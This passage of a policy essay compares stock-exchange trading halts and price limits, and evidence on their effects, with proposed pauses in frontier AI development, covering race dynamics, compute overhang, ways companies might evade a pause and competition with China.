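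The two results conflict less than they seem to. The teams in the 2016 model choose once and can't react to each other, so information only shows them what they could gain by taking a risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so information also reassures a firm that rivals will answer its restraint with their own. This suggests that publishing how close each developer is to a pause threshold could either ease or worsen a race, depending on whether rivals can also see and respond to each other's decisions to slow down.

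Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come closest to modelling a threshold. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum of one, while a safety threshold rises steadily at a speed g. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on a measure of the danger that the firms face if they race from the threshold onwards:

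- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and staying at the threshold are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down, and staying at the threshold is stable.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off at the threshold, but neither can get there alone. In one such case, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 on the model's scale, which is 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing at once, and that difference is enough to keep the race going.

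Even in this model, the threshold doesn't make anyone speed up. Development below it carries no risk, so two firms that are level develop at maximum speed whether or not they plan to stop there. A leader already above the threshold may race further ahead before pausing to let its rival catch up, which resembles an attempt to secure a lead before a freeze. But that leader chooses when to stop instead of having a pause imposed by an outside rule, and it is already moving as fast as it can.

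The labs in Gan's model can't speed up near a threshold either, because each chooses a single share of computing power to spend on research for the whole period. But in one of his results, a safety rule does make labs race faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. This would undo part of the rule's benefit, though the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. Both of these risk estimates depend on the starting risk the model assumes.

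### Race games in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people played an AI race and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Falling behind led players to choose the unsafe option. Fernández Domingos and Han also planned to compare groups facing different levels of risk, but the data did not support the difference they expected.

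*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives the rules of the game and repeats the game with language models as players. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The only drawback of an unsafe choice is a higher risk of losing everything at the end. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The language models tended to play extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more, so language models may be poor substitutes for people in this kind of research.

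The experiment supports one part of the argument that developers would race, which is that people take more risks when they are losing. It can't show a magnet effect because the players don't know when the race will end, and nothing they do brings the end closer. Researchers could test the effect directly by stopping both players once one of them reached a known level of progress, then compare that version with one in which only the leader had to stop.

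### If developers are already racing

Another objection is that a threshold can speed developers up only a little, because they already go as fast as they can. Gan's figures give this some support. Even if all three labs raised the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 95%, the maximum in the model, the race would shorten only from 18 months to 14.6.

But developers could still go faster in some respects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held back some of their work this year, and Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow. A company worried about its rank before a freeze could reverse such measures within days. It might gain only a little speed, but it would do so by cutting precautions while the most capable models yet were under development. A rush could therefore do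 more harm than the time saved would suggest.

Competition also accounts for some of the current speed of AI development. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he believes a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence gives others a reason to race. A threshold is unlikely to create this rivalry, but an industry-wide freeze could make it much more valuable to be ahead when the freeze begins.

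If developers did speed up, outsiders would struggle to identify the cause. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If so, progress would accelerate towards any high threshold, whether or not crossing it triggered a pause, just as a falling price may reach a halt level through momentum alone. To detect a magnet effect, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar developers that the rule did not cover, and there may not be one.

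A race to the threshold is most plausible when a pause would be long, keep every company at its current level, and begin while the leaders are close together. Under current commitments, only the last condition reliably applies. For now, companies are more likely to hold back or avoid measurement than to rush to cross the threshold first.

Even without a magnet effect, a threshold close to the dangerous level could fail. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares relying on such a threshold to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

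## What happens after a halt and in markets that stay open

Even if nobody rushes to trade before a halt, it can still fail by only postponing trouble or moving it elsewhere. Soon after the 1987 crash, the economist Eugene Fama argued, as Hautsch and Horvath summarise it, that halts merely delay volatility until trading resumes. Economists have since tested whether halts postpone volatility, delay price discovery, or drive trading into markets that stay open.

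### Three possible harms

Suppose bad news lowers the value of a share from $100 to $85 on an exchange with a 10% daily price limit. The price falls to $90 and stays there, because few people will pay $90 for something worth $85. The next morning it falls to $85.

The $5 fall on the second day is a volatility spillover, because without the limit it would have happened on the first day. Price discovery is also delayed, so anyone who uses the $90 price overnight to value a fund or loan collateral has the wrong figure. Migration occurs if shareholders who can't sell at $90 sell something else on the first day, such as a futures contract or shares in a similar company.

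These harms don't always occur together. A short halt might make trading rougher for half an hour and still help traders find the right price sooner.

Volatility figures can also mislead. Analysts often measure volatility by adding up the squares of daily price changes. A fall of $15 in one day gives 225, while falls of $10 and $5 on separate days give 100 + 25 = 125. Measured volatility is 44% lower in the second case, though shareholders lose the same $15.

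### Shares that hit the limit in Tokyo

Kenneth Kim and Ghon Rhee (1997) produced the best-known evidence against price limits. They compared shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange that hit their daily limit between 1989 and 1992 with shares that moved at least 90% of the way to the limit without reaching it. If the limit made no difference, the two groups should have behaved similarly afterwards.

Instead, shares that had hit the limit took longer to return to normal volatility. Their prices more often kept moving in the same direction, which suggests that the limit had stopped them before they reached their new value. Trading in these shares also increased the next day, while trading in shares that had nearly hit the limit dropped sharply. Kim and Rhee concluded that limits postpone volatility, delay price discovery and interfere with trading. Guillaumie and colleagues cite similar findings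 on price discovery from Istanbul and Kuala Lumpur. In Kuala Lumpur, even limits as wide as 30% did serious harm.

However, shares that hit a limit may differ from near misses to begin with. Suppose 200 shares have each risen 9% and the limit is 10%. Over the rest of the day, half have a volatility of 1% and half have a volatility of 2%. By the earlier formula for a random price, about 32 of the less volatile shares and 62 of the more volatile ones will reach the limit. The more volatile shares therefore make up about two thirds of the hits but little more than a third of the near misses. If they remain twice as volatile as the others the next day, the average squared return will be about 43% higher among the hits than among the near misses, even if the limit has no effect.

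Near misses are also, by definition, shares whose prices stopped rising or fell back before reaching the limit. If there had been more good news to price in, a share would have hit the limit and would not be in the comparison group.

In *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, Brugler and Linton (2014) used an imaginary limit to demonstrate the problem. The shares they examined had a real limit of 10%, but they treated 7% as the limit and compared shares that passed it with shares that peaked between 6% and 7%. No rule affects trading at 7%, yet after falls, the shares that had passed it had about 180 more trades over the next half hour than the near misses, and significantly higher volatility. A researcher using the usual method would have wrongly attributed these differences to a trading limit.

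This weakens the Tokyo evidence on volatility and trading volume more than it weakens the argument that price limits delay price changes. If a limit keeps a price from falling below $90, the price can't reach $85, whatever happens in the comparison group. But we can't tell from the comparison how much of the later volatility the limit caused.

### New York halts and matched periods

Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, compared halts in individual shares with "pseudohalts", which are periods of uninterrupted trading. They matched each pseudohalt to a halt by time of day, length and change in share price, after adjusting for the overall market's movement.

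Lee and colleagues found that on the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, but the extra volume lasted into the third day. Heavy media coverage explained part of the difference, but they still found a separate effect of the halt after controlling for it.

These figures probably overstate the harm. Exchange staff called these halts at their own discretion, often when they expected news or saw a large imbalance of orders. Traders can be much less certain about one share than about another that moved by the same amount, and media coverage measures that uncertainty only roughly. The halts were also very different from today's automatic pauses. Hautsch and Horvath note that the older halts could last for hours and that traders could not change their orders in the meantime.

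### Pauses of a few minutes

Hautsch and Horvath studied the five-minute pauses that US exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010. From 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, they selected 195 with enough trading before and after to measure the effects minute by minute. They compared these with 1,755 price moves of more than 5% in five minutes in the same shares before the rule existed.

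After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as after a comparable move without one, and it stayed high for about 30 minutes. Bid-ask spreads were about 20% wider for an hour. Part of the increase in both came before the pause.

Price discovery improved after sharp rises but not after sharp falls, when prices settled quickly with or without a pause. In the years before the rule, a share that rose sharply typically kept rising for another three or four minutes before its price settled. With a pause, the price implied by traders' orders was close to its later stable level within about a minute, before trading resumed. This analysis leaves out 37 pauses after which the price did not settle within an hour, so it may overstate the improvement.

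The volatility result may be too unfavourable to pauses. Until the rule changed in 2013, a share generally had to move 10% in five minutes to trigger a pause, but a move of just over 5% was enough to enter the comparison group. Some of the paused shares may therefore have been in more turbulent markets from the start. Hautsch and Horvath found no significant difference in average volatility between the two periods, but the individual price moves could still have differed in severity.

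Newer evidence from Tokyo, in Kasahara and Yamada's *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (2026), is more favourable. The exchange sets its triggers for single-share pauses in yen instead of percentages. A ¥30 trigger is a 3% move for a share priced at ¥1,000 but only 2% for one at ¥1,500, so the second share is more likely to pause after the same percentage move. Kasahara and Yamada used these differences to separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the price move that triggered it.

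The Tokyo study of pauses found that they reduced later volatility, narrowed bid-ask spreads and helped price discovery. Its method assumes that a share's price level affects trading after a sharp move only through the pauses. This could be wrong, for example because the smallest permitted price change is a larger percentage of a low-priced share. The method still addresses the main weakness of Kim and Rhee's study. The two Tokyo studies can both be right, since a daily limit can hold a price away from its new value overnight, while a pause lasts only minutes.

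### Whether a longer halt helps

The London Stock Exchange in effect ran an experiment on the length of halts. When a share's price moved too far, the exchange stopped continuous trading for five minutes while it collected orders for an auction. It then added a random delay of up to 30 seconds so that nobody could time a misleading order for the last moment. Some halts therefore lasted up to 10% longer than others by chance.

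Brugler and Linton used this variation to study halts in July and August 2011, a turbulent period. When a halt followed a price fall, a longer halt led to noisier prices, measured by how much returns fluctuated over intervals of 10 or 30 seconds. The number of trades and the trading volume did not change significantly, so Brugler and Linton suggest that liquidity was poorer after longer halts. When a halt followed a price rise, its length made no significant difference.

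The delay was random, so this comparison is cleaner than most, but the result is fairly weak. It rests on 164 halts after falls, or 144 for the half-hour results. The average effect was statistically significant at the 5% level over half an hour but not over five minutes. A longer halt had no significant effect in the typical case, and mainly made very noisy trading afterwards more likely. The experiment also can't show whether a five-minute halt is better than none, because every share in it stopped for at least five minutes.

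Still, the result fits Hautsch and Horvath's suggestion that exchanges could shorten their pauses without losing much. In their data, traders' orders pointed to a new price soon after the pause began, although traders kept placing and cancelling orders until the pause ended.

### Calmer markets without a comparison

Guillaumie and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 8,896 halts on European exchanges between April and December 2016. They removed halts without enough normal trading before and after, which left 4,250. Volatility was lower in the ten minutes after a halt than in the ten minutes before, but spreads were wider. Spreads were widest in the first two minutes and then narrowed.

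They acknowledge that they had no proper control group. A halt begins just after an unusually large price move, so volatility would often have fallen over the next ten minutes anyway. Their finding on spreads is harder to explain this way, since one would expect spreads to narrow as a market calms down.

In a crisis, by contrast, spreads narrowed over a series of halts. On June 24, 2016, the day after the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union, European exchanges halted trading more than a thousand times, often repeatedly in the same share. The average spread was about 60 basis points (0.6 percentage points) narrower after the last halt in such a series than before the first. Again, this may be mainly because the morning's panic had passed.

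The effect of the US market-wide halts of March 2020 is also hard to isolate. The exchanges' working group concluded in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed volatility without causing harm, and the World Federation of Exchanges also judged them effective. But every 7% fall before 3:25 p.m. triggers a halt, so there were no equally large falls without a halt to compare them with. Three of the four halts also came soon after the opening, when trading is usually at its most volatile, so on most mornings the market would be expected to be calmer 15 minutes later even without a halt.

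New York's first market-wide halt, in October 1997, seems to have reduced liquidity into the next day. The early close cancelled many limit orders that were good only for that day. According to Guillaumie and colleagues' summary of Goldstein and Kavajecz's *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, traders were unwilling to resubmit them the next day, which left the order book thin.

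### Where trading goes during a halt

Subrahmanyam's 1994 paper, the source of the magnet theory, also includes a model with two markets, a dominant one where most trading takes place and a smaller satellite. A circuit breaker stops both. As a halt becomes likely, some traders move their orders from the dominant market to the satellite. Liquidity moves with them, because market makers can offer better prices where more of their customers have no private information. Price swings therefore also decrease on the dominant market and increase on the satellite.

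In this model, traders switch markets before the halt, even though it will stop both markets. Coordination between exchanges can prevent people from trading elsewhere during a halt, but not from switching markets beforehand.

Guillaumie and colleagues studied European shares that continued to trade on a smaller exchange while their main exchange had halted them, and found that traders mostly did not move to the smaller exchange. Traders there cancelled more than twice as many orders as they placed, and volatility fell by about 70%. The spread between buying and selling prices rose from 40 to 110 basis points, or from 40 cents to $1.10 on a $100 share. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" halt. The smaller exchange was open, but most traders were waiting for the main exchange to set a price.

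When a smaller exchange halted a share, trading did move to the main exchange, where orders rose by 28% and spreads hardly changed. This kind of migration seems fairly harmless, because the traders went to the market best able to handle their orders.

American traders have been more willing to use other trading venues. Before the Flash Crash, the NYSE could slow trading in a volatile share by switching it temporarily from electronic trading to a manual auction. Brugler and Linton recount that many traders later told regulators they could just send their orders to other exchanges. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a study of delayed NYSE openings between 2002 and 2005, which found that trades elsewhere contributed significantly to price discovery during the delays. Trading elsewhere can therefore undermine a halt, but it can also reduce the harm from a badly timed one.

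Since 2010, a pause in trading a single share in the United States has applied on every exchange, but traders can still turn to other shares. In November 2016, a false report about the earnings of Vinci, a French construction company, sent its shares down 19% in seven minutes. Euronext Paris halted trading in them once during the fall and twice during the recovery, which took about six minutes, including the halts. Shares in Eiffage, a competitor that the report did not concern, fell about 3%, and trading in them increased while Vinci was halted. Guillaumie and colleagues think speculators were probably using Eiffage to bet on the price at which Vinci would reopen.

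Brugler and Linton tested for such effects more systematically in London. They compared how other large shares traded after one share was halted and after one narrowly avoided a halt. During falls, price noise in other shares in the same industry rose only about half as much after a halt as after a near miss. This suggests that halting the most volatile share helped to stop the noise from spreading. During rises, a halt made trading in other shares busier and noisier, both within the industry and outside it.

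The finding for falls is encouraging, but it rests on nine halts and seven near misses and was not significant at the 5% level under a simpler statistical method. The near-miss group again includes more shares that were recovering, which probably made it look calmer. That bias can't explain the apparent benefit of halts during falls, but it may exaggerate their harm during rises.

### August 24, 2015

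The most serious case of prices diverging between linked markets involved exchange-traded funds. Such a fund holds a collection of shares, and investors trade the fund itself on an exchange. Arbitrageurs normally keep its price close to the value of its holdings.

On Monday, August 24, 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. The S&P 500 was never down much more than 5% that morning, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not stop trading. But SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 individual shares and exchange-traded products in a research note that December. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, roughly five times as much as the index.

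Arbitrageurs would usually buy such a fund and sell its holdings until the gap closed. That morning, many of the holdings had not started trading or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not be sure what the fund was worth. They also could not sell those holdings to protect themselves against a further fall. Pauses in the funds themselves also stopped the purchases that would have raised their prices. The limits applied to rises as well as falls, so a fund that recovered quickly could trigger another pause.

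Another cause was that many investors had left instructions to sell at any price if a fund fell far enough, and these orders reached a market with few buyers. But the episode still exposed a weakness in pausing each security separately. Although every pause might have been reasonable for a single share with an erratic price, together they cut the links between prices that depended on each other. Hautsch and Horvath found a milder form of this in their sample, where shares moved less closely with their industry and the wider market after a pause.

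The Brady commission wanted to prevent this problem by halting linked markets at the same time. Single-share pauses can't do that without stopping a large part of the market whenever one company has bad news.

In 2017, the SEC approved changes by US exchanges to how a paused share reopens. Previously, if a share's main exchange had not managed to hold an auction, other exchanges could still resume trading in it. Now they must wait for that auction.

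### What an orderly auction achieves

The reopening auction may explain much of the difference between good and bad halts. During a pause, traders on Nasdaq could place orders without the risk that a faster or better-informed trader would immediately trade against them. Hautsch and Horvath found that many used the pause to bet against the recent price move. Traders eventually cancelled about 70% of the order volume they placed during a pause, compared with more than 80% in normal trading. Most of the orders placed during a pause were still in place when trading resumed, so traders were not placing them only to test the market.

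Guillaumie and colleagues measured how much of the price uncertainty around a halt the auction itself resolved. They estimated this uncertainty from how far prices after the halt differed from what earlier trading would have predicted. On average, the auction price resolved about 34% of it, compared with 12% for auctions that exchanges hold at midday regardless of volatility. The auction therefore gave the market a better starting price but left about two thirds of the uncertainty to ordinary trading.

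An auction can reduce the part of a price fall that occurs only because sellers arrived before buyers, but it can't remove the part that reflects real news. This was Greenwald and Stein's original argument, and evidence from the 1987 crash gives it some support. Brugler and Linton describe a study of the Tel Aviv exchange, which suspended some shares on October 20 and 21 and let others trade. The suspensions reduced order imbalances and excessive price swings but made no lasting difference to those shares.

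Price discovery is delayed whenever a rule keeps a price from reaching its new value, and the delay does the most harm under daily price limits. Spreads widened after short halts in both the American and European data, though not in the newer Tokyo study. The effect on volatility is less consistent. Volatility was clearly higher after the long New York halts and the Nasdaq pauses, but short pauses in Tokyo reduced it.

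When a halt pushes trading to other markets, the damage depends mostly on which markets stop and where traders normally look for a price. It was small when a minor European exchange halted a share and the main exchange stayed open. It was much greater on August 24, when trading in funds and in the securities they held stopped and restarted at different times. An orderly auction is difficult under those conditions because buyers need the prices of related securities to decide what to bid.

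## What an AI pause could postpone or move elsewhere

Like a trading halt, an AI pause could postpone trouble or move it elsewhere. Developers might save up progress and release it when the pause ends. They might shift to work the pause does not cover, or fall behind companies and countries that never stopped. No AI pause has been long or broad enough to measure these effects, so most of the evidence comes from arguments and models.

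### Progress that builds up

A model's abilities depend on how much computing power its developers have and how well they use it. If a rule stops them from training more powerful models while chipmakers carry on as before, unused computing power accumulates, creating what is called an overhang. When the rule ends, developers can use all of it at once, and abilities jump instead of rising gradually. This could be more dangerous because people would have less time to find and fix the faults of one generation of models before the next arrived.

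Opponents of a pause made this argument in 2023, mainly about hardware. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold (2^(10/2.5)) during a ten-year pause. They also expected existing models to improve during the pause, since cheaper computing lets a model try many answers to a problem and check them.

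Later versions of the argument are more alarming because AI now does part of the research that improves AI. They concern an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do this research so fast that each generation arrives much sooner than the last. AI Futures Project has proposed a deal called Plan A to prevent one. The United States and China would stop software progress from about 2030 but continue to add computing power, which could help make AI safer. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) warns that this would make an explosion much faster if the deal collapsed. Computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make an explosion about five times as fast:

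- In 2033, it would be 5² = 25 times as fast, so an explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks.
- In 2040, it would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast and would take less than a day.

Unused algorithms would accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms and an international body would ban the dangerous ones, so a country that broke the deal could use all the banned algorithms at once. If a country expected another to break the deal, it would also have a reason to break it first.

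The same arithmetic suggests that even a short pause could gain little. In the early years of Plan A, computing power grows about fivefold a year, or about 50% every three months. Three months of that growth would make an explosion about 1.3 times as fast, shortening it from 12 months to 9. A three-month pause in software progress would therefore delay the explosion by three months but also shorten it by about three months, when time matters most. This is only an extrapolation, because Forethought applied the rule to pauses of several years. But *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) also warns that pausing and restarting too early may leave people with the same amount of time in the critical period, or even less.

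### Why the jump might be smaller

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a large jump can happen only if either the restriction ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and only if developers can then catch up with where they would have been without it.

Suppose AI would normally improve by one point a month, and a six-month pause begins when it is at 50. If developers can catch up completely, AI jumps to 56 as soon as the pause ends. If progress only resumes at its old rate, AI starts again from 50 and stays six points below where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts expects the result to fall between these cases but does not know where. Full catch-up is unlikely, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. New models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and useful data, all of which a pause would reduce.

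wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, takes the point about investment much further. In this view, money drives most of the short-run progress in AI, investors are easily frightened, and a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. wolajacy sees this as a reason not to pause, but it also weakens the overhang argument, since developers without money can't make a sudden leap. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers a very long stop unlikely because people would not forget about such a valuable technology. Neither offers measurements. Still, a critic who expects investment to collapse can't also expect a huge jump soon after the pause ends.

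A pause can also cover the inputs that would otherwise accumulate. Forethought suggests banning new computing capacity and chip factories, then letting software improve slowly. This would leave much less in reserve, and governments could add hardware later if they needed it. However, adding computing power is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than improving software, because developers can run very large models that reason in readable text. Better software might produce models whose reasoning people can't follow, and secret projects can steal it more easily. Carlsmith notes that as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes a restriction becomes more dangerous. Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first but is not sure which approach is safer.

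### What people could learn during a pause

Unlike a pause in a market, an AI pause could change the outcome it delays. In the earlier example, the share was already worth $85 when the price stopped at $90. Traders might use the time to work out what the news meant, but the delay did not change the news. During an AI pause, researchers could discover that a planned model was unsafe, or find a better way to train it, and developers might then build something different. The same capability could arrive later with much less risk.

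A pause would therefore still have some value even if a complete jump followed it, provided that safety research advanced while capabilities stood still. How much researchers could learn depends on the models they already have. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Researchers can learn far more about what goes wrong from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. AI Impacts also considers time most valuable when dangerous models are near, so a jump through that stage would be especially harmful.

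Extra time matters less if researchers can do the same safety work without it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The developer can expand safety research without changing the dates of new capabilities by taking computing power from customers. Taking it from capability research instead delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to grow but also keeps people exposed to each level of danger for longer.

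In Gan's main example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces this to 51%. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. Both rules had the same limit on how much service customers could lose. The result depends on how quickly he assumes safety research reduces the danger, but it suggests that a pause is worth much less if developers do no extra safety work during it.

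### Work that the pause does not cover

The AI Futures Project has modelled how long several restrictions would postpone advanced AI. Lifland reports the results for training delays and waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping the share of computing power that developers may use for capability research.

| Restriction | What could continue | Estimated delay |
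|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | All other research | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Research with older models, and other uses of the new one | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | The same | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |
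| 15% cap on computing power for capability research | Serving customers and safety research | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

After the six-week training delay, the developer makes up about 94% of the lost time, probably because its researchers keep running experiments and improving their methods, and the delayed run benefits from what they learn. In market terms, nearly all of the progress spills over to the period after the pause.

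A 14-day waiting period is a third as long as the training delay, but it would gain about five times as much time. This is partly because the training delay happens once, while the waiting period would apply to every new model. The waiting period also restricts a more important activity. If AI does much of the research, having to use older models slows everything that depends on that research.

The cap is broader still because it applies to capability research, which Larsen and Dean define to include experiments, the preparation of training data, the training of more capable models and the AI systems that help with any of these. In their example, capability research uses 64% of a company's computing power. Reducing this to about 20% would let the company increase the share that serves customers from 19% to 51% and the share for safety and other research from 4% to 11%. A developer could not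 avoid such a cap by starting one training run instead of another.

How much research a pause covers therefore matters more than how long it lasts. A long delay to one activity slows AI progress little if researchers can advance in other ways, while a partial restriction on nearly all capability research can slow it much more. Larsen and Dean argue that any policy that slows AI must either reduce an input to AI research, such as computing power or labour, or make developers use it less efficiently.

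The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and a waiting period to have more effect in the long term. AI Futures Project also notes that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. A year gained from such a cap could therefore be less useful to safety researchers than a year gained just before AI becomes dangerous.

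### How far to trust the modelled delays

The waiting-period figures are midpoints of wide ranges. They also rest on the assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate and say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

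The forecasts behind these estimates can change quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in November that full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Before that update, even the member of the group who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. One reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation group, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors.

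The order of the estimated delays is more reliable than the exact numbers. Each delay is the difference between a forecast with a restriction and one without it, so some errors affect both forecasts and partly cancel out. But all the estimates in the table come from one organisation that wants AI development to slow down, and no one can yet check them against a real slowdown.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which comes from outside the organisation, gives some support to limits on computing power. It models an AI system's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, progress in algorithms comes from experiments, which need computing power. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon eventually halves too. A time horizon that had doubled every six months would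 then double every twelve. However, the model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is what the cap is meant to delay. It therefore supports the idea that computing power matters, but not the estimate of one year.

### Ways around a broad restriction

Even a broad rule can fail to stop important work. AI Futures Project considers a strict pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. They could not train new frontier models, but they could generate a large stock of training data before the pause began. Their researchers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Companies could also use the computing power reserved for customers for research, for example by training on customers' conversations or by paying another firm to generate data and sell it back to them.

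Developers could also hide restricted work or relabel it. In a fuller version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) say they worry most about companies using outside computing power and misclassifying capability research. Capability research is hard to separate from safety research because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Small violations also matter when a cap is tight. If a company could use only 15% of its computing power for capability research and secretly used another 5%, it would exceed the cap by a third.

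The same problem affects rules that do not mention computing power. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around a waiting period by using a new model on unmonitored computers. He therefore wants companies to report how they use all their computing power and wants outside auditors to check the reports.

### Companies and countries that carry on

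The most disputed form of migration is the movement of AI work to developers the pause does not bind. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause mainly because less careful rivals might carry on. Governments likewise worry that other countries, especially China, might carry on, and this worry is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full stop.

China is not far behind the US in AI. AI Futures Project puts the US lead at about four to eight months, and StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. According to Brookings, a shortage of computing power holds back Chinese developers, particularly start-ups.

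A US pause could also slow Chinese AI developers. They can train their models on the answers of US models (distillation), use published US methods, or steal private ones. For this reason, AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. This implies that Chinese developers would move at only a third to two thirds of the US pace without new US work to copy.

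Some evidence suggests that US models are being copied on a large scale. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing this, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the Chinese models. *America First*, a newsletter post, proposes measuring how much each new foreign model depends on the publicly available abilities of US models. If that dependence proved large, US companies could slow the whole field by coordinating among themselves.

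During "hidden" halts on smaller European exchanges, traders waited for the main exchange to set a price. Chinese developers who rely on US models might similarly slow down during a US pause, though nobody has tested this. The parallel is only partial, because these developers would continue their own research and could copy any US models that were already available.

People draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about copying. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on computing power so that democracies can build a commanding lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lead of a few months means little if another country can steal it overnight. In Parrack's view, slowing down would give US companies time to improve their security, while the US kept its roughly ninefold lead in computing power, which is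 more durable.

A leading US company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that it would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, because extra computing power does not speed up research in proportion. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and still speed up again if China came too close. This argument depends on the United States keeping its lead in computing power, and would weaken if export controls failed or if China pooled its computers while US companies kept theirs separate.

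Another key question is how much time safety research needs. If an extra year or two would be enough, as Amodei suggests, the US lead might provide much of that time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, US companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

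A single company faces a similar choice. Alexander (2026, *Against SURA*) opposes a company stopping alone without a plan for what to do if others continue. If a global pause proves impossible, he would prefer that careful companies keep their lead until AI is close to superintelligence, then stop together for as long as that lead lasts. They could then use very advanced models for safety research, but they would have to correctly judge the last safe moment to stop.

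In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company could stop training now and resume if others did not follow. Meanwhile, its researchers could work on alignment and products, so it would not have to lose them to rivals. Irving doubts that it would be easier to get companies to promise to pause if others did, since they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. His proposal does not avoid this problem entirely, because the company would still have to decide how long to wait for the others.

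## How traders exploit price limits

In the magnet effect, traders rush to trade because a limit may lock them in. Other traders want the price to reach the limit because they can make money when it does. In China, some large investors buy a share on the day it hits its upper limit and sell it the next day to people who noticed the share because it hit the limit.

Both kinds of buying can speed up a price rise near the limit, so price data alone can't distinguish them. The buyers' later trades are more informative, because someone who feared missing out on a share should want to keep it, while someone exploiting the limit sells at the first opportunity.

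### An invented trade

Suppose a share closed yesterday at 10 yuan, so a 10% limit stops it from trading above 11 today. Good news has made it worth 10.80, but nobody is sure of that figure. The price is 10.80 by early afternoon.

1. Speculators buy a million shares at an average of 10.95 yuan. They also leave a large order to buy at 11, which absorbs any selling, and the share closes at its limit.
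2. That evening, television programmes discuss the shares that hit their limits. Viewers assume that the limit stopped this one before its price had caught up with the news.
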